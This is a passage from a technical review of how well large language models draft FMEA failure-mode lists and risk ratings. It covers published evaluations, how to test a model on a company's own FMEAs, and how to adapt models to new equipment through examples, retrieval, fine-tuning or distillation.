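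An AI can list a system's components correctly and still lose some of them in later steps. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on two safety methods other than FMEA and found that both models failed to follow up on the output of earlier prompts. A short script can catch the simplest case by flagging every listed component that has no row in the final table.

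Giving the model good documents helps with the first stage. *From Documents to Database* (2025) compared the failure locations that a model listed for 12 types of equipment with those in expert FMEAs. With the whole guide document in the prompt, precision was 99% and recall was 84%, so the model missed about one location in six even under nearly ideal conditions.

People and models may also miss failure modes at different stages of the analysis. Renu (2025), in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*, gave Microsoft Copilot US recall records for child car seats and brake lights and asked for the top ten defects of each. Renu, who has industrial FMEA experience, analysed the same records by hand. Copilot covered more components but gave only one failure mode for each, while Renu covered fewer components and gave several for each. The limit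 of ten defects encourages this trade-off, and the comparison involved only one analyst. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should ask how else each component in an LLM's draft could fail.

### A hundred car reviews, with an LLM as judge

Many tests give AI an easier task than drafting. El Hassani, Masrour and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven FMEA*, tested whether LLMs could find the failure mode in a car owner's review. They filtered about 227,000 reviews down to some 18,000 that were negative and named a part, then drew 100 at random, 20 each on doors, tyres, seats, wheels and windows. Two experts independently identified the failure mode in each review and settled their differences by discussion. Three LLMs did the same task, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the experts' answer.

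| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Reviews scoring 1 or 2 | Reviews scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.35 | 2.04 | 4 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 8.07 | 2.34 | 6 | 87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.13 | 2.73 | 11 | 80 |

GPT-4o judged its own answers alongside those of other models. It didn't rank its own first, so there is little sign that it simply favoured them, but it could still have favoured answers worded like its own. El Hassani and colleagues note that the two OpenAI models gave similar results and that Gemini described failure modes in different words. Gemini's lower score may therefore partly reflect its wording.

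The threshold of 6 is also doubtful. El Hassani and colleagues based it on manual comparisons and on a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch for agreement between raters. On that scale, "substantial" agreement starts just above a kappa of 0.6. But kappa corrects for chance agreement and a similarity score doesn't, so the two numbers are hardly comparable. The judge's scores also varied between runs. One answer got an 8 or a 9, both above the threshold, but the same variation between 5 and 6 would change the headline figure. Engineers could set a better threshold by reading a sample of the answers that scored from 4 to 7 and deciding which they would accept in an FMEA.

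Experts' mistakes caused some of the lowest scores. The judge gave a 1 whenever only the expert or only the LLM had found a failure mode. In one case, GPT-4o missed a real failure mode in a complaint that three child seats don't fit in the back row. But when a reviewer wrote that the car handled badly in rain or snow, the LLM recorded a failure mode and the expert didn't. El Hassani and colleagues agreed with the LLM, but its answer still scored a 1.

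With 100 reviews, the 95% interval is about 84% to 96% for GPT-4 and 79% to 93% for GPT-4o, so the test doesn't establish which is better. More importantly, every model was given the complaint to read, so the 91% can't be used to estimate how many failure modes a model would miss if nobody had complained about them yet. El Hassani and colleagues also had the LLM propose causes, controls and all three ratings. The experts found the answers appropriate, but the study didn't test the ratings quantitatively, because car reviews contain no data that could justify them.

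More recent work has found mixed results for LLMs as judges. *PHMForge* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.0 rate 30 industrial maintenance scenarios that human experts had also rated. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.71 for whether the reference answers were correct but only 0.55 for whether the scenarios were realistic. The LLM rated realism too generously. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three LLM judges agreed well with people on whether explanations of software failures identified the right cause, but they passed explanations more readily than people did. An LLM judge can save time on obvious matches, but a lenient one will hide omissions by accepting a vague row as a match for a specific failure mode.

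### Six consumer products

For *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams gave ChatGPT 3.5 only the name of a product and asked for its failure modes, an FMEA table, risk mitigations and advice. They ran the test in November 2023 on six products with a history of recalls, which were fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry-erase boards and bath toys. Thirteen product-safety professionals returned 24 assessments, none for bath toys.

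| What the experts assessed | Mean score (1 to 5) | Share rating it good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure modes | 3.38 | 79% |
| Correctness of the failure modes | 3.25 | 71% |
| Severity ratings | 2.58 | 46% |
| Occurrence ratings | 2.35 | 30% |
| Detection ratings | 2.30 | 35% |

The experts liked the lists better than the risk ratings. However, their opinion of whether the lists were complete is weak evidence, because an expert can notice an omission only if the missing item comes to mind. One expert complained that the fire-extinguisher draft did not identify the pressure vessel, a part so critical that third parties regularly inspect it.

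Collier and colleagues then gave the same prompts to three other tools and tabulated the failure modes each produced. Counting the entries gives a rough measure of recall.

| Tool | Valid failure modes named, out of 46 | Invalid failure modes named |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 31 (67%) | 1 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 32 (70%) | 1 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 28 (61%) | 2 |
| Perplexity | 18 (39%) | 0 |

Every tool missed far more failure modes than it invented. True recall was probably even lower than measured, because the list of 46 failure modes seems to come largely from the tools' own answers and would therefore mostly leave out anything all four overlooked. Every failure mode on the list except leaking battery acid in a bath toy was named by at least one tool.

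The table also lists an exploding vessel among the items ChatGPT 3.5 identified, despite the expert's complaint. The draft may have named the hazard without treating the vessel as a component. Whether this counts as an omission depends on the matching rule, which a tester should write down before seeing the results. The rule also determines whether an entry in the wrong column counts as an omission. For example, ChatGPT listed strangulation as a failure mode of window blinds and a slippery grip as a failure mode of a hammer, but strangulation is an effect and a slippery grip is a cause. An engineer can move such entries to the right column in a few seconds.

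Together, the two versions of ChatGPT named 42 of the 46 failure modes. Collier and colleagues suggest combining several models, although they found doing so by hand a huge burden. Combining models may help less with newer ones if they resemble each other more. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to name the same limitations of cancer research papers, while human experts named different and complementary ones. Appraising papers is a different task from identifying failure modes, but the result is a reason to add a second person before adding a fourth model.

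### Evidence from newer models

The SAE paper *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. General-purpose LLMs received architecture diagrams of several car systems, extracted the components and signals, classified the components and filled in a complete FMEA form. Against expert-validated answers, they were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and between 70% and 90% accurate on the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. Poorly drawn diagrams made the output much less accurate, and the models couldn't reliably devise new detection measures.

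Neither figure measures the share of failure modes that the models found. If 92% were the recall for components, and the models found 80% of the failure modes of each component they identified, the draft would contain about 74% of all failure modes. Measured accuracy also depends on how the reference answers were produced. An expert who corrects a model's draft may accept a reasonable rating that differs from the one they would have written on a blank form, so accuracy measured this way will be higher than accuracy measured against an FMEA written beforehand.

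Tests of 2026 models on related tasks suggest that omissions have become less frequent but haven't gone away. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) includes tasks in which a model must collect a complete set of items from scientific papers. On one, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94.8% and a recall of 86.9%. On a harder one, processing the papers one by one instead of all together raised the recall of the open-weight model Gemma 4 from 49.6% to 71.2% but lowered its precision from 69.7% to 65.6%. An engineer could try the same with an FMEA by prompting for each component separately and then for the interfaces, at the risk of a few more wrong rows.

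A tool's built-in completeness checks can make an analysis look more complete than it is. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 for a hazard analysis based on STPA, a method that looks for commands that become dangerous when a controller gives, withholds or mistimes them. All 15 hazards had at least one unsafe command linked to them, and all 156 unsafe commands had a safety constraint. But the software had created the 156 slots in advance and derived a constraint for each, so this result was guaranteed and doesn't measure how many hazards the analysis missed. The model also marked none of the slots as not applicable, so it may have filled in some that an analyst would have struck out. An FMEA tool that reports a failure mode, cause and effect for every component has the same limitation.

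A developer can nearly eliminate invented failure modes, but only by accepting more omissions. *Intelligent Operational Risk Management Using the Enhanced FMEA Method and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a system for welding truck chassis that rejects any answer not already in the company's PFMEA records, which initially covered 20 similar welding processes. This restriction stops the system from proposing any new failure mode, real or invented, so it will miss those specific to the new chassis. The first process took four failed attempts, after which the quality manager approved the drafts for the next three processes.

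Three approvals in a row are weak evidence. If the manager approved only 37% of such drafts in the long run, three in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a draft is correct, since reviewers sometimes accept wrong drafts, and a manager has no list of the failure modes the draft should have contained.

### Why ratings are harder than lists

A model can draft much of a list of failure modes from general knowledge, but the ratings depend on facts about the particular product and plant. Severity depends on how the product is used. A valve that sticks shut is a nuisance on a garden hose but can be fatal in a sprinkler system. Occurrence ratings depend on local records, and without them a model can only supply a typical value. Detection depends on the plant's controls. In the welding study, leak tests and examination of cut welds lowered the detection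 rating for porosity to 4. A plant without these tests can have the same porosity and need a much higher rating.

Collier and colleagues gave ChatGPT no rating scales and no list of controls, so a person with the same prompt would also have had to guess. This explains some of the experts' complaints, such as the complaint that ChatGPT rated nearly every hazard as likely and hard to detect. It doesn't explain why strangulation got different severity ratings in different rows of the same table, or why a dehumidifier that floods a house got a severity of only 5.

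When the same model repeats a task, its ratings also vary more than its lists of problems. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) had GPT-4o look for usability problems in separate sessions. Its judgments of whether a problem existed agreed 82% to 85% of the time, but its severity ratings agreed only 56% to 57% of the time. Collier and colleagues also got different numbers from the same prompt, sometimes with columns missing, and they advise companies to save every version.

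A fixed output format solves the simpler half of this problem. According to the welding study, Xu (2025) combined a system hierarchy with FMEA entries in JSON, a text format with named fields. Software can then reject a row without a severity rating, but it will accept a 5 in one run and an 8 in the next for the same row, because both are valid. Turning off a model's random variation, where the supplier allows it, can make the runs agree, which is useful for audits. However, the model may repeat the same wrong rating.

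Small rating errors compound because the RPN is the product of the three ratings. With a severity of 9, an occurrence of 4 and a detection rating of 5, the RPN is 180. Rating each one point too low gives 8 × 3 × 4 = 96, and rating each one point too high gives 10 × 5 × 6 = 300. A one-point change affects the RPN more when the rating is low. Raising severity from 9 to 10 increases the RPN by 11%, while raising occurrence from 4 to 5 increases it by 25%. In this example, the RPN is most sensitive to the occurrence rating, for which a model usually has the least evidence.

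Action Priority does not protect against one-point errors in the severity, occurrence and detection ratings. For a failure mode whose correct priority is High, each rating can be one point too low, correct or one point too high, which gives 27 combinations.

| Result | Combinations, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Action Priority High | 12 |
| Action Priority Medium | 12 |
| Action Priority Low | 3 |
| RPN of 100 or more | 26 |
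| RPN below 100 | 1 |

A one-point error in either severity (from 9 to 8) or occurrence (from 4 to 3) is enough to lower the priority to Medium. A team that acts only on High would drop this failure in more than half of the combinations, whereas a team with an RPN threshold of 100 would drop it in only one. The comparison would be different for a row with an RPN close to 100.

The 70% to 90% accuracy in the SAE study looks less reassuring in this light. If the errors are independent, all three ratings are right in only 34% to 73% of rows. Whether this matters depends on the size of the errors, which an accuracy figure does not measure. After comparing a frontier LLM with human experts on a data-analysis task, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* that LLM tests in general should measure the spread of the answers and the size of the errors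 as well as the average.

An LLM may not use better local evidence even when it has it. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), LLMs received the verdict of a specialist fault-diagnosis tool and then gave their own. In 295 cases the tool was right and the LLM on its own was wrong, and the LLM's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them (47.5%). In 99 cases the LLM alone was right, and its final answer was wrong in only 15 of them. If a company has a reliable program that calculates occurrence from its records, it should copy the result straight into the table instead of asking an LLM to weigh it.

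Younus and colleagues list reduced subjectivity as a benefit of automated scoring. A model can apply a written scale more consistently than a tired team, but it needs the scale, the intended use and the current controls in the prompt. It should leave a rating blank if the evidence is missing, because the team is more likely to discuss a blank than a plausible rating.

### A test that a company can run

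A company can't predict from published scores how well a model will do on its own products, but it can measure this with a few finished FMEAs.

1. Choose a finished FMEA that the model can't have seen, including through the company's search system. Add any failures that appeared in service later, and keep the result hidden.
2. Give the model and a second team of engineers the same drawings, functions, current controls and rating scales.
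3. Write the matching rules in advance, including how to treat a right answer in the wrong column.
4. Put both drafts into the same format, and have two engineers match the rows to the hidden FMEA without knowing which draft is whose. An LLM can suggest matches, but the engineers should look at every unmatched row themselves.
5. Count omissions and inventions separately, and count omissions with a severity of 9 or 10 on their own.
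6. Run the model about ten times with the same inputs, and record its exact version.

The second team is the expensive part, so a company may want to limit the test to one subsystem. Without that team, nobody can tell whether a recall of 60% is poor or about what competent engineers achieve. Suppose the hidden FMEA has 80 failure modes, ten of them with a severity of 9 or 10, and one run gives these results:

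| | Second team | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rows proposed | 60 | 70 |
| Rows that match the hidden FMEA | 48 | 50 |
| Valid failure modes that the hidden FMEA lacks | 9 | 8 |
| Inventions | 3 | 12 |
| Failure modes of severity 9 or 10 found, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |

The model's recall is 50/80, or 63%, slightly better than the second team's 60%. Its precision is 58/70, or 83%, compared with the team's 95%. Counting every unmatched row as an invention would have lowered the model's precision to 71% and repeated the unfairness in the car-review test. The last row is the most worrying because the model missed four of the ten most serious failure modes, while the team missed one. Ten cases are too few to be sure of the difference, so the company should repeat the test on other products before relying on it.

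The second team also makes it possible to estimate how many failure modes everyone has missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. The second team found 57 valid failure modes, of which 48 (84%) were already in the hidden FMEA. If the two teams worked independently, the hidden FMEA contains about 84% of all the failure modes, and the total is about

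80 × 57 / 48 = 95

The hidden FMEA would then be missing about 15 failure modes. The true number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to think of the same failures and overlook the same ones.

Repeated runs show whether the model's omissions are random. If each run has an independent 70% chance of listing any given failure mode, three runs together will list about 97% of them. If the model lists the same 70% every time, three runs will still give only 70%, and the rest have to come from documents or people. Invented failure modes also accumulate over the runs, so the engineers should check the entries in the combined list, not just count them.

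*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a system that generated 30 reports on the same test failure. The paper measures consistency as the share of those reports in the largest group of similar ones. A model that leaves out the pressure vessel all 30 times could score 100%, so this measure is only useful alongside recall.

The company should compare ratings only on the rows that the model and both teams have in common. It should record how often the Action Priority differs, and how often a rating differs by three points or more. If the two teams assign different priorities to 20% of these rows, a model that differs from each team on 25% is not much worse than another group of engineers. If the model differs on 50%, the company can still use its list of failure modes and have the team assign the ratings.

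## Adapting a model to another product, plant or industry

A model that works well on one plant's pumps can fail on another plant's compressors, or even its pumps. The two settings may differ in their equipment and operating conditions, in how common each failure is, or in what the labels and ratings mean. Each difference needs a different remedy, so it helps to identify what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

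Even machines of the same type can have different failure modes if their components differ. A wind turbine's pitch system, which turns the blades to control how much power they take from the wind, can be electrical or hydraulic. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* compares 130 turbines with electrical systems and 150 with hydraulic ones. The most common failure mode in the electrical systems was a battery losing capacity or voltage (65 records), while in the hydraulic systems it was leakage combined with mechanical play (29 records). The two systems' lists of the seven most common failure modes don't overlap, so a model trained on the electrical systems would have learned mostly about parts such as batteries, and nothing about hydraulic cylinders.

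Models that read sensor signals are especially sensitive to such changes. In *FreqCondNorm*, Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026) trained a model on public datasets of bearings, gearboxes and jet engines. It reached 99.2% accuracy on one bearing dataset after training on labelled examples from that dataset. When they left each fault-diagnosis dataset out of training in turn, accuracy on the unseen data was 82.1% for one set of bearings, 24.7% for another and 9.9% for a gearbox. A simple network trained from scratch on the gearbox data reached 99.3%, so the signals do contain the information needed to diagnose faults. Raounak and colleagues conclude that transfer works within a family of equipment, but the 24.7% was also for bearings, so transfer is unreliable even within a family.

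The second kind of change is in how common the failures are. Suppose 10% of the work orders at one plant are for seal leaks. Another plant has the same pumps but cleaner water, and only 1% of its orders are for leaks. If leaks look the same in both plants' notes, engineers can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. The odds of a leak are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability, and

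new odds = old odds × (odds of a leak at the new plant / odds of a leak at the old plant)

If the model gives a note a 50% probability, the old odds are 1 and the new odds are (0.01/0.99) / (0.10/0.90), or 1/11, which is a probability of about 8%. A note needs an original score of about 92% to have a 50% probability at the new plant, so a plant that keeps the old threshold of 50% will get many false alarms. Someone has to count the leaks in a sample of the new plant's orders before making this correction.

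The hardest change to notice is a change in what a code means. The wind-farm operator used to file pitch repairs under rotor blades or central hydraulics. A model trained on those codes would look wrong to an operator with a separate pitch code, even if it identified every repair correctly. Codes can also mean different things to different people, because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, everyone who assigns failure mode codes has their own mental model of the asset. The meaning of a rating varies too, because organisations use different scales.

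Reviewing about 50 of the model's errors in the new setting will often show which change is responsible. If the model repeatedly confuses the same two labels, the labels probably mean something different there. If it misreads notes that local technicians find clear, the equipment or the vocabulary is new to it. If most of the errors are false alarms for a failure that is rare at the new plant, the threshold is probably wrong.

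| What to rebuild | Why the old version fails | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The same word can name different parts | Collect local abbreviations, machine names and codes |
| Rating scales | The same number can mean a different frequency or harm | Give the model the current scales, and convert old ratings or leave them out |
| Examples | They may describe failures that the new equipment can't have | Choose FMEAs of equipment with similar hardware |
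| Thresholds | They depend on how common each failure is | Recalculate them from local counts |
| Test set | It measures performance in the old setting | Have local engineers label new cases |

The test set should come first, because without it nobody can tell whether the other changes helped.

### IBM's library of 714 FMEAs

Replacing the examples can be quick if a company already has many FMEAs. *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built at IBM around a library of 714 FMEAs written by experts. An engineer types a short description of the equipment, such as "electrical submersible pump". The tool uses embeddings to find the most similar equipment in the library, and the engineer ticks the relevant examples. An LLM then drafts a list of components from the description and the examples. The engineer corrects the list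 before the tool goes on to how each component degrades, what influences the degradation and which maintenance could prevent it.

Lynch and colleagues measured accuracy only for the component list. They kept 72 FMEAs for testing and 71 for choosing the settings, and took the examples from the other 571. To automate the test, they used the retrieved examples without having an engineer select from them. The table shows the recall for components with the best order of examples.

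| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 15 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 17.6% | 52.1% | 60.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.5% | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 4.7% | 42.3% | 48.2% |

Llama 3's precision also rose, from 16.5% with no examples to 56.9% with 15. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current one would probably find more components without examples.

The examples could help by showing the expected format or by supplying relevant content. *FMEA Builder* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, helps to separate the two effects. Llama 2 found 22.9% of the failure locations with no examples, 24.3% with one randomly chosen example and 55.9% with relevant ones, so the format alone helped it very little. The format helped Flan-UL2 more. That model went from 3.1% with no examples to 17.6% with a random one and 45.4% with relevant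 ones. Some of the further gain from relevant examples may come from having more of them, since the random condition used only one.

Relevant examples also contain many of the answers, because centrifugal pumps have much the same parts. Copying those answers is useful, but it makes the 60.5% figure a poor guide to how the tool would perform in a new industry. IBM could measure performance on unfamiliar equipment by removing every pump from the library and then testing the tool on a pump.

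### Matching generated entries to the experts' entries

Scoring a component list by computer requires more than matching identical words, because "seal" and "mechanical seal" may be the same part. Lynch and colleagues convert every entry into an embedding and measure how similar each generated entry is to each expert entry. They exclude pairs below a chosen similarity threshold. The program goes through the expert entries, starting with the one that has the closest match, and pairs each with the most similar unused generated entry. Recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of expert entries, and precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of generated entries.

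Suppose the expert lists an impeller, a casing, a mechanical seal, a drive-end bearing and a non-drive-end bearing, and the model lists an impeller, a seal, a bearing and a motor. The similarity is 0.85 for the seals and just over 0.8 for "bearing" with either of the expert's bearings. With a threshold of 0.8, the program makes three pairs, because "bearing" can match only one of the expert's two bearings. Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.9, only the impellers would match, and recall would fall to 20% and precision to 25%.

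Two studies that use this measure are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold and embedding model. The scores can also be too high or too low. "Inlet valve" and "outlet valve" may be matched because their embeddings are similar, even though they are different parts, and a valid component that the expert forgot counts as an error. An engineer should read a sample of the matched pairs and the unmatched entries before relying on the scores.

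### Combining several models

Different models, or the same model with its examples in a different order, produce different lists. Lynch and colleagues merge the lists by grouping similar entries and keeping the groups that appear in at least a chosen number of lists. Raising that number favours precision over recall, because only entries found in many of the lists are kept.

The next table applies the average scores to one piece of equipment with 20 components in the expert's list, so the counts are approximate.

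| Setting | Recall | Precision | Components found, out of 20 | Unmatched entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone, 15 examples | 0.605 | 0.569 | 12 | 9 |
| Five lists, keep every entry | 0.669 | 0.457 | 13 | 16 |
| Three lists, keep entries in at least two | 0.558 | 0.658 | 11 | 6 |
| Five lists, keep entries in all five | 0.309 | 0.910 | 6 | 1 |

The paper's abstract gives a recall of 0.669 and a precision of 0.91, but no single setting achieved both. The setting with 0.91 precision would give an engineer a list of six components with few errors, and the engineer would have to remember the other 14.

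For a first draft, keeping every entry makes more sense, since an engineer can quickly delete "motor". However, this finds only about one more component than Llama 3 alone and adds seven more entries to delete. Agreement between lists may be more useful for sorting entries than for discarding them. The tool could show the entries that all five lists contain first and the rest below.

Lynch and colleagues also had a reliability engineer with decades of experience create 100 new FMEAs with the tool. Generating, reviewing and correcting each one took four hours on average, compared with several person-days traditionally. But only one expert took part, and the traditional figure comes from an earlier publication. Nobody made the same FMEAs without the tool, so some of the saving may come from having a good library to copy from, or from replacing a group of experts with one person. The drafts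 probably also needed a lot of correction, since each FMEA still took four hours.

Existing FMEAs can also help with fault diagnosis. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), giving an LLM knowledge from an FMEA raised the share of expected causal chains that its reports included from 34.3% to 70.6%. The expected chains came from the same FMEA, so this measures how well the LLM used the FMEA, not whether the FMEA was right.

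### Using manuals when no similar FMEA exists

*FMEA Builder* acknowledges that many types of equipment fall outside IBM's library. For these, *From Documents to Database* uses operation and maintenance manuals instead of past FMEAs. An LLM first removes headers, footnotes and other clutter from the text, which the tool splits into chunks of up to 1,024 characters. It also summarises each table, so that a search can find the table by its summary. When an engineer asks for the failure locations of an air handling unit, the tool retrieves the most relevant chunks and adds them to the prompt.

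The test covered 12 types of equipment with an average of 21 failure locations each. The LLM was Granite 3, a small model with 8 billion parameters.

| What the model received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 5% | 11% |
| The 3 most relevant chunks | 66% | 62% |
| The 5 most relevant chunks | 66% | 72% |
| The whole document | 99% | 84% |

The documents averaged 26 pages. Current models can easily read that much in full, so a plant with one manual per machine has little reason to split the manuals up for retrieval. Retrieval becomes necessary when the relevant facts are spread over thousands of pages.

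These scores are probably higher than a plant would get from real manuals. The IBM researchers wrote the test documents themselves, put the correct failure locations in them and added misleading tables about similar equipment. The test therefore shows that a small model can find the answers in a document that contains them. A real pump manual may explain how to replace a seal without describing how the seal fails. Manufacturers write manuals for the conditions they expect, so a manual for a pump in clean water may not cover slurry.

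### Retrieval or fine-tuning

Retrieval supplies a model with information for each question, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at BMW, using car manuals and 3,456 tickets about vehicle quality problems. The tickets are full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. Retrieval gave more correct answers than fine-tuning on both datasets. With retrieval, an open-weight Llama model matched GPT-4o on the manuals.

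The test suits retrieval because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single ticket or manual section, so the right answer was always in one place. The questions were therefore like "What did we do about this fault last time?" rather than "How could this new part fail?"

Sturm and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of an answer, which applies to FMEA rows too. Let G be the cost of running the model, V the cost of checking its answer, H the cost of doing the job by hand, S the chance that the answer is right and R the chance that the user tries again after a wrong one. The expected cost C is

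C = G + V + (1 − S) × (R × C + (1 − R) × H)

Setting C equal to H gives the break-even point:

S = (G + V) / H

R cancels out. Sturm and colleagues assumed that checking an answer costs $0.10 and finding it by hand costs $1, so a model has to be right a little more than 10% of the time to save money. The unadapted model cost $1.43 per answer on the quality tickets, so it fell short of that. If an engineer needs 10 minutes to write an FMEA row and 3 to check one, at least 30% of the drafted rows must be right. If checking takes 8 minutes, the figure is 80%. The formula assumes that the engineer catches every mistake, and it doesn't account for missing rows.

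The July 2026 comparison by Damarla and Zhu, on FailureSensorIQ, appears to favour fine-tuning. Their retrieval method, which uses no LLM, scores each answer option against similar options from the training questions:

score = average similarity to the two closest correct options − 0.75 × average similarity to the two closest incorrect options

| Method | All questions | Questions with five options |
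|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unadapted | 55.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with solved examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 39.7% |
| Retrieval without an LLM | 73.4% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 88.0% | 82.4% |

However, the fine-tuned model did much worse on altered questions, and because the data was split at random, neither of the two best methods was tested on new equipment. Holding out all 544 questions on power transformers would have been a better test of transfer. The comparison also omits the option most companies would choose, an LLM that reads the retrieved material before answering.

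Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, tested a fine-tuned model in a second setting, the FailureSensorIQ benchmark. They had LLMs write about 13,600 questions from 906 Panasonic documents and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, the model's score on new Panasonic questions rose from 41.6% to 56.4%, and its accuracy on FailureSensorIQ rose from 34.0% to 49.6%. When a smaller Qwen model wrote them, accuracy on FailureSensorIQ fell from 34% to 27%, even though the Panasonic score rose from 28.5% to 41.7%.

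On altered FailureSensorIQ questions, the Qwen model scored 0% before and after both kinds of fine-tuning. Guessing would score higher, so the answers were probably in the wrong format, and the score is weak evidence of what the model knows. Retrieval made almost no difference to the Panasonic scores, contrary to the BMW result. Its effect evidently depends on the documents, the search and the questions.

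Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's performance, depending on the training data. In *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026), fine-tuning on raw technical documents, with no questions and answers, made the model worse, while retrieval improved it.

Retrieval is the better default for facts, such as which seal a pump has, because an engineer can update them by replacing a document. Fine-tuning is more useful for unwritten habits, such as how a team uses a catch-all failure code.

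### Training a small model on a larger model's reasoning

Plants that don't want to send their records to an outside supplier can run a small model on their own computers and train it on answers and explanations from a larger one. Lin and colleagues used this method, known as distillation, with their synthetic training questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 40.1% to 51.1% on FailureSensorIQ, about the same as the 51.3% scored by Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times its size. Each training run took less than an hour on two high-end graphics processors.

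Part of the improvement was in how the models answered. Before training, Ministral 8B chose only the right option on 26.4% of the questions and several options, including the right one, on another 41.1%. After the most successful training, these figures were 49.4% and 15.4%. The share of questions on which it chose a single wrong option also rose, from 18.9% to 29.1%. The model clearly learned to commit to one answer, but it is harder to tell how much it learned about machines.

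The larger model's explanations were less important than its accuracy. Training on answers without explanations reduced Llama's score from 51.1% to 45.9% but raised Ministral's from 44.0% to 51.8%. When Lin and colleagues paired the explanations with wrong answers, their three small models each lost 13 to 24 percentage points. A plant should therefore have engineers check a sample of the generated answers before training on them, especially for unusual equipment, where the larger model is most likely to be wrong.

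### Comparing the four methods

| Method | Data | Skill | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past FMEAs as examples | A library with similar equipment | An engineer to choose examples, and a simple search tool | Add approved FMEAs and remove outdated ones |
| Retrieval from manuals | Manuals and specifications for the actual equipment | Extracting text and tables, and testing the search | Replace documents when they change |
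| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of checked questions and answers | Machine learning, plus experts to label the data | Retrain and retest when labels, equipment or the base model change |
| Distillation | Lists of equipment and failure modes, a larger model and a real test set | Machine learning, plus experts to check the generated answers | Generate new data, then retrain and retest |

All four need a local test set. The first two are easier to correct, because an engineer who finds a wrong statement can delete the example or document it came from. Removing a single fact is harder after fine-tuning or distillation.

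### Do models still need re-engineering for each setting?

Younus and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that developers must often re-engineer models for different industrial contexts. The gearbox result shows that this is still true of models that process sensor signals. For models that process text, the evidence now suggests that adaptation requires a different kind of work.

*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* used GPT-5.4 without retraining to label 16,316 records from 280 turbines of 12 models at 31 wind farms. The recorded running time was under seven hours, and using the model cost $369, not including the researchers' time. However, the researchers first had to map 123 old equipment codes to 99 new ones, define six types of maintenance and group the records by hardware. GPT-5.4 then drafted a separate list of failure modes for each group.

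A check of 800 records approved 94.8% of the equipment codes but only 77.5% of the failure mode results. The check was fairly lenient because it passed any specific label the model had kept unless the record contradicted it. GPT-5.4 also labelled 101 work orders as gearbox replacements, which seemed too many to the operator. On closer reading, 48 were the main account of a replacement, 34 were further or possibly duplicate accounts, and the rest were plans, related work or unclear. A team that based an occurrence rating on all 101 would have counted roughly twice the true number of replacements.

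The results of De Silva and colleagues are consistent with this. General models beat practitioners without being retrained, but did worse when they weren't given a description of the equipment. General models therefore remove much of the retraining, but people still have to supply local knowledge and test the results for each new setting. This work can be cheaper than retraining, and engineers can do more of it themselves.

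The evidence is weaker for drafting complete FMEAs. The wind-turbine records all came from one operator, and the IBM tests used examples and test cases from one library. A more convincing study would test a finished tool at a second company, measure its recall on that company's FMEAs, and record how many hours of adaptation each improvement took.

### Starting without a library

A company with no past FMEAs can start with the documents it has, usually a parts list, manuals, drawings and work orders. ISO 14224 can supply the starting vocabulary, as it did for Raj. An LLM can then draft the first FMEA from these documents, one component at a time, while engineers correct each step before the next begins.

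Engineers should take extra care with the first few FMEAs, because the company will use them as examples for the rest. An omission in the first pump FMEA could easily reappear in the next ten. It makes sense to start with one product from each major family, such as a pump, a fan and a conveyor, rather than three similar pumps. Engineers should also write at least one FMEA without the model and keep it out of the library, so they can test the model against it.

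The company is unlikely to match IBM's results with its first five FMEAs. Llama 3 found 52.1% of the components when given five examples, but those were the five closest matches among 571. If the company has FMEAs only for a pump, a fan and a conveyor, none of them will help with a transformer, and the transformer's manual will be a better source.

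## Explaining a model's output to the engineers who must approve it

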